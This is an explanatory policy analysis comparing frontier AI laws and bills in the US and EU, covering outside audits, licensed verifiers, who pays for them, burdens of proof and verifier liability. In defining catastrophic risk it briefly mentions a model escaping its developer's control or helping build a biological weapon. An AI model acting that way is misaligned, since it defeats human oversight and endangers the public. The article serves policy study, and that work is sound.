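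## How frontier AI laws and bills divide the burden

Lawmakers call the most capable AI systems "frontier" models. None of the main laws on these models pays critics to attack a developer's safety study. Some make developers hire an outside verifier, and others rely on developers' own reports. The table shows how the main laws and one federal bill answer the four questions about proof and payment, as of early December 2026:

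| Measure | Who must persuade? | Who pays at first? | Who chooses the verifier? | Who bears the cost in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, not yet law) | Secretary of Commerce, to halt a model | Developer | Developer, but the largest must also hire a licensed one | Developers, and taxpayers for most oversight |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Attorney general, to impose a penalty | Developer | Developer | Developers, who also pay fees for oversight |
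| California SB 53 (in force) | Attorney general, to impose a penalty | Developer | Developer, if it uses one | Mostly developers |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (certification by January 2028) | Verifier, to win certification | Whoever hires the verifier | Whoever hires the verifier | Depends on the contract |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Attorney general, to impose a penalty | Developer | Developer, if it uses one | Mostly developers |
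| EU AI Act and code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Developer, to show compliance; European Commission, to restrict a model | Developer, and taxpayers for official tests | Developer, and the AI Office for official tests | Developers and taxpayers |

None of these measures requires a developer to persuade a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. Developers may recover some of what they pay by charging customers more.

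### The FRONTIER Act's size limits

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026). It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but requires outside checks only from bigger companies:

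| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit and continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) |

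These limits largely remove the worry that small companies can't afford verification. A $20 million study is at most 2% of what a large developer has spent on AI over three years.

The audit requirement applies only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a company that spends heavily but sells little is exempt. Safe Superintelligence, which is well funded but has no product, wouldn't need an audit until its revenue passed $50 million, however capable its models became. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the limits but not lower them. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

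Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed it. They may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would still want to be hired again. Developers can also restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on their premises. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

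Large developers also pay a fee, but it covers only the cost of registration. Taxpayers would have to fund the more demanding work of licensing IVOs and reading their reports.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The annual audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. An IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. For example, the model might help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

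The system in the running example could pass this test before anyone had studied it, since the developer's profit alone exceeds the expected harm. But the developer would still face an assessment, because the bill orders one directly and requires a report at least every six months. How much new testing an IVO does would depend on the Under Secretary's regulations and on the plan the IVO submits to get its licence.

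The developer chooses its IVO from the licensed ones. The bill has no rule on who pays the IVO, though presumably the developer would. It also doesn't repeat the ban on payments that depend on results. It leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, who must require IVOs to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Assigning IVOs at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, would probably require a change to the bill.

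Other provisions make a lenient IVO less useful to the developer. The IVO must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the findings, and must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

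An IVO with more clients has more to lose if its licence is revoked. In the earlier example, a verifier that reported a serious danger gave up $20 million of expected profit, because it had a 50% chance of losing $40 million of future work from the developer. If that developer is the IVO's only client, its licence is worth $40 million. Even if the Under Secretary repeated one study in five and always spotted a softened report, softening would cost the IVO only $8 million on average, less than the $20 million it would lose by reporting honestly. With five such clients, the licence is worth $200 million, so softening would cost $40 million on average and honest reporting would be more profitable. But if the chance of anyone noticing is only 5%, the average cost falls to $10 million, and softening is again more profitable.

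An IVO's warning doesn't stop a release by itself. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO then gives its opinion on whether that is enough. The developer sends a report with this opinion to the Under Secretary. The bill itself doesn't make the developer follow the IVO's advice, although regulations could require the developer to fix problems in some circumstances.

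The duty to hire an IVO might also never begin. It starts up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that can take on a client. If no organisation qualifies, very large developers would need only the annual audit.

### Halting a dangerous model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has four steps:

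1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and share all the information behind it.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, based on a written finding. Each renewal needs a new finding.
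4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court, which can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary has the burden of persuasion at the hearing, but the standard of proof may be low. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", which in federal contracting rules means enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the burden will protect developers less than it would before an independent judge.

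A 45-day halt would cost the developer in the running example about $123 million in profit, which is a good reason to make the government justify the halt. That would be easier under the bill than justifying a ban was under the 1976 chemicals law. The EPA lost its asbestos ban partly because it hadn't ruled out milder measures, whereas the Secretary could halt a model even if the developer might be able to correct the fault.

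Finding the evidence could be harder than meeting the standard. At the running example's prices, the US government's AI testing agency couldn't afford even one study a year. For very large developers, the Secretary could rely on IVO reports. An IVO must also refer any imminent catastrophic risk it discovers to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers don't need an IVO, and those in the lowest tier don't need an auditor either. The Secretary would then depend mainly on developers' own reports, so a small developer's model would be harder to stop than an equally dangerous one from a very large developer.

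### Suing a verifier

The FRONTIER Act protects licensed IVOs from almost every claim over a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed. Victims can sue only for death or serious physical injury, so a business that lost money could recover nothing. Victims must also show by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than "more likely than not", that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm.

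The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. A victim would have to show that the IVO intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that followed the bill's rules and official guidance is automatically cleared of wilful misconduct.

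Most of the evidence of what the IVO intended would be in its own files. The victim can't demand those files until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request. The victim may therefore lose because they couldn't get the emails that would prove their case.

The three main disputes under the bill look like this:

| Who must persuade | What they must show | What they can see beforehand |
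|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Commerce, at a hearing | Adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Developers' reports and, for the largest, IVO reports |
| Developer, challenging a final order in court | The order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | All the information behind the provisional order |
| Victim, suing an IVO | Clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct | Public reports, but no compelled disclosure |

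The bill requires developers to pay for the routine evidence and the government to justify a halt. Its strictest standard of proof applies to injured people, who have the least money and information.

IVOs should get some protection from liability because no verifier could accept paying for all the harm caused by unsafe systems it passes. If, as before, 10% of systems are unsafe and a study misses one in five of those, a verifier would pass an unsafe system in 2% of its studies. If it had to pay for the full $10 billion of harm, its expected liability would be $200 million per study, against a profit of $4 million.

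The bill's protection goes much further than this problem requires. Congress could instead make IVOs liable for careless work up to, say, $100 million. An honest verifier's expected liability would then be at most $2 million per study, which it could pay out of its profit, and a careless or dishonest one would risk damages as well as the loss of its licence.

Victims could still sue the developer, because the bill leaves states' general liability laws in place. The IVO's immunity therefore matters most when the developer can't pay for all the harm, as might happen after a catastrophe. The immunity doesn't apply to smaller accidents, such as a chatbot injuring one person.

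Members of the public have little other influence under the bill. They can report safety incidents, but the Under Secretary is required to review only developers' reports. Only the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general can seek penalties, and the bill provides no money for challengers.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a safety framework or annual audits until a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

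The rules on payment are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The developer chooses an auditor with relevant expertise and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other (Latham & Watkins). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with a weak framework could pass easily. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by letting the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

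Illinois charges developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering its whole law, the radio station Rewind 93.5 reported when lawmakers passed the bill, while the federal fee would cover only registration. But the Illinois penalties are fairly weak, at most $3 million per violation, so a developer that skipped a $20 million study might save money unless the attorney general could prove several violations. The federal bill's penalty of up to $1 million a day could exceed the cost of that study within three weeks. Private citizens also can't sue under the Illinois law.

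### Reports and registries in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither law requires them to use any. New York initially passed an audit rule similar to Illinois's, according to the NYU Stern Center, but the final law leaves it out. Dunne (2026) sees the three state laws as a coordinated set, in which California requires public disclosure, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits.

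MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the three laws have nearly identical definitions. California's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that spent $1 billion on AI and had $100 million in annual revenue would not have those duties, but would need an audit under the FRONTIER Act.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, officials will probably enforce the law only in egregious cases. The advocacy group has a good point, because the attorney general must prove a violation and may know little beyond what the developer has published.

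California has since begun preparing a market for verifiers. Stan reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to certify IVOs by January 2028. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, counts both bills as enacted. It also describes a new Virginia law that orders a study of how the state could license IVOs.

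Neither Californian measure requires a developer to hire a verifier. Certification could help customers and insurers recognise competent verifiers, but a developer with something to hide can choose not to hire one. The scheme will become much more useful if another law requires verification, because California will already have decided who is qualified to do it.

### The European Union's approach

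The EU AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Unless the developer can disprove this, it must test the model, reduce the risks and be able to show that it has complied.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show that its own methods are adequate. Those that sign the safety chapter promise to appoint qualified outside evaluators in addition to testing their models themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and can't find a suitable evaluator. The industry group CCIA describes the code as letting providers choose internal assessments instead of external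 ones, which makes the exceptions sound broader than they are. But qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers may often use the second exception.

Signatories also promise some outside evaluators free access to their models, which removes one cost but doesn't cover the evaluators' time. The developer still appoints the evaluator for the evaluations that the code requires.

The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, can get around this by testing a model itself or appointing independent experts to test it. It can demand access without first proving that the model is dangerous, so it avoids the problem that kept the EPA from ordering chemical tests. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026, can also trigger an investigation by issuing an alert about a specific risk. A third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents from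 a developer, according to Stan.

The Commission must justify stronger action. It can order a developer to reduce a risk only if its evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern. It can also restrict or withdraw a model. European taxpayers fund the official tests, and the enforcement units are small, so the AI Office will probably be able to examine only a few models in depth.

### Who wants mandatory audits

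Leading developers have supported several of these measures. OpenAI backs the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. Anthropic's reason was that leading companies already follow similar testing procedures voluntarily. Such a rule costs those companies little and makes their competitors follow similar procedures. Developments Today suggests that OpenAI may also want predictable rules instead of widely differing state standards.

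CCIA opposes mandatory audits because it thinks they would create inflexible costs without making anyone safer. The cost objection is weak when the rules apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI, but the safety objection is stronger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Gujarat's mandatory audits were also often false until the rules on choosing and paying auditors changed, which is a reason to design mandates well rather than reject them.

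Some analysts would start with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, likewise see California's SB 53 as a critical first step because it generates evidence lawmakers can use later. They also want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Disclosure costs far less than verification, but it requires the public to trust the developer's account of its own tests.

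Supporters of outside verification disagree about who should provide it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, wants licensed verifiers to compete. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that detailed rules would soon be outdated and that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical standards out of the law. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that independent verification would help insurers, who have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks.

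Competition could improve verifiers' methods, but developers might choose the least demanding verifier. It's also hard to see how an IVO is fully accountable for outcomes when the people it harms can almost never sue it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises relying on assessors that companies select, and proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. Such a body would address the conflict of interest more directly than licensing does.

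In a separate proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government should check AI systems at first, because no independent private market for this work exists yet, and gradually hand the work over to approved companies. Checks could then begin before the first independent verification organisation (IVO) gets a licence. But the plan would need far more money than the US testing agency has now.

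A proposal published by Brookings goes further than any current measure. Every frontier model would need a government licence, based on an audit by an approved body, and would get it automatically if the regulator did not decide within a set time. As with the 60-day limit in the 1938 drug law, a short-staffed regulator could let a dangerous model through by not finishing its review in time.

The most heated dispute is over whether a federal law should replace state ones. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues for a single national statute because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed a June 2026 draft from the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

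The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but its limits on the states have no end date. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general consumer laws, but they couldn't set their own rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. California's and Virginia's plans to certify verifiers might survive if they stay voluntary for developers.

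The bill does not delay its limits on state laws, but it gives developers a year after it becomes law to publish their first federal framework and arrange their first audit. California might therefore be unable to enforce its own framework rules during that year, before the federal duties apply. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.
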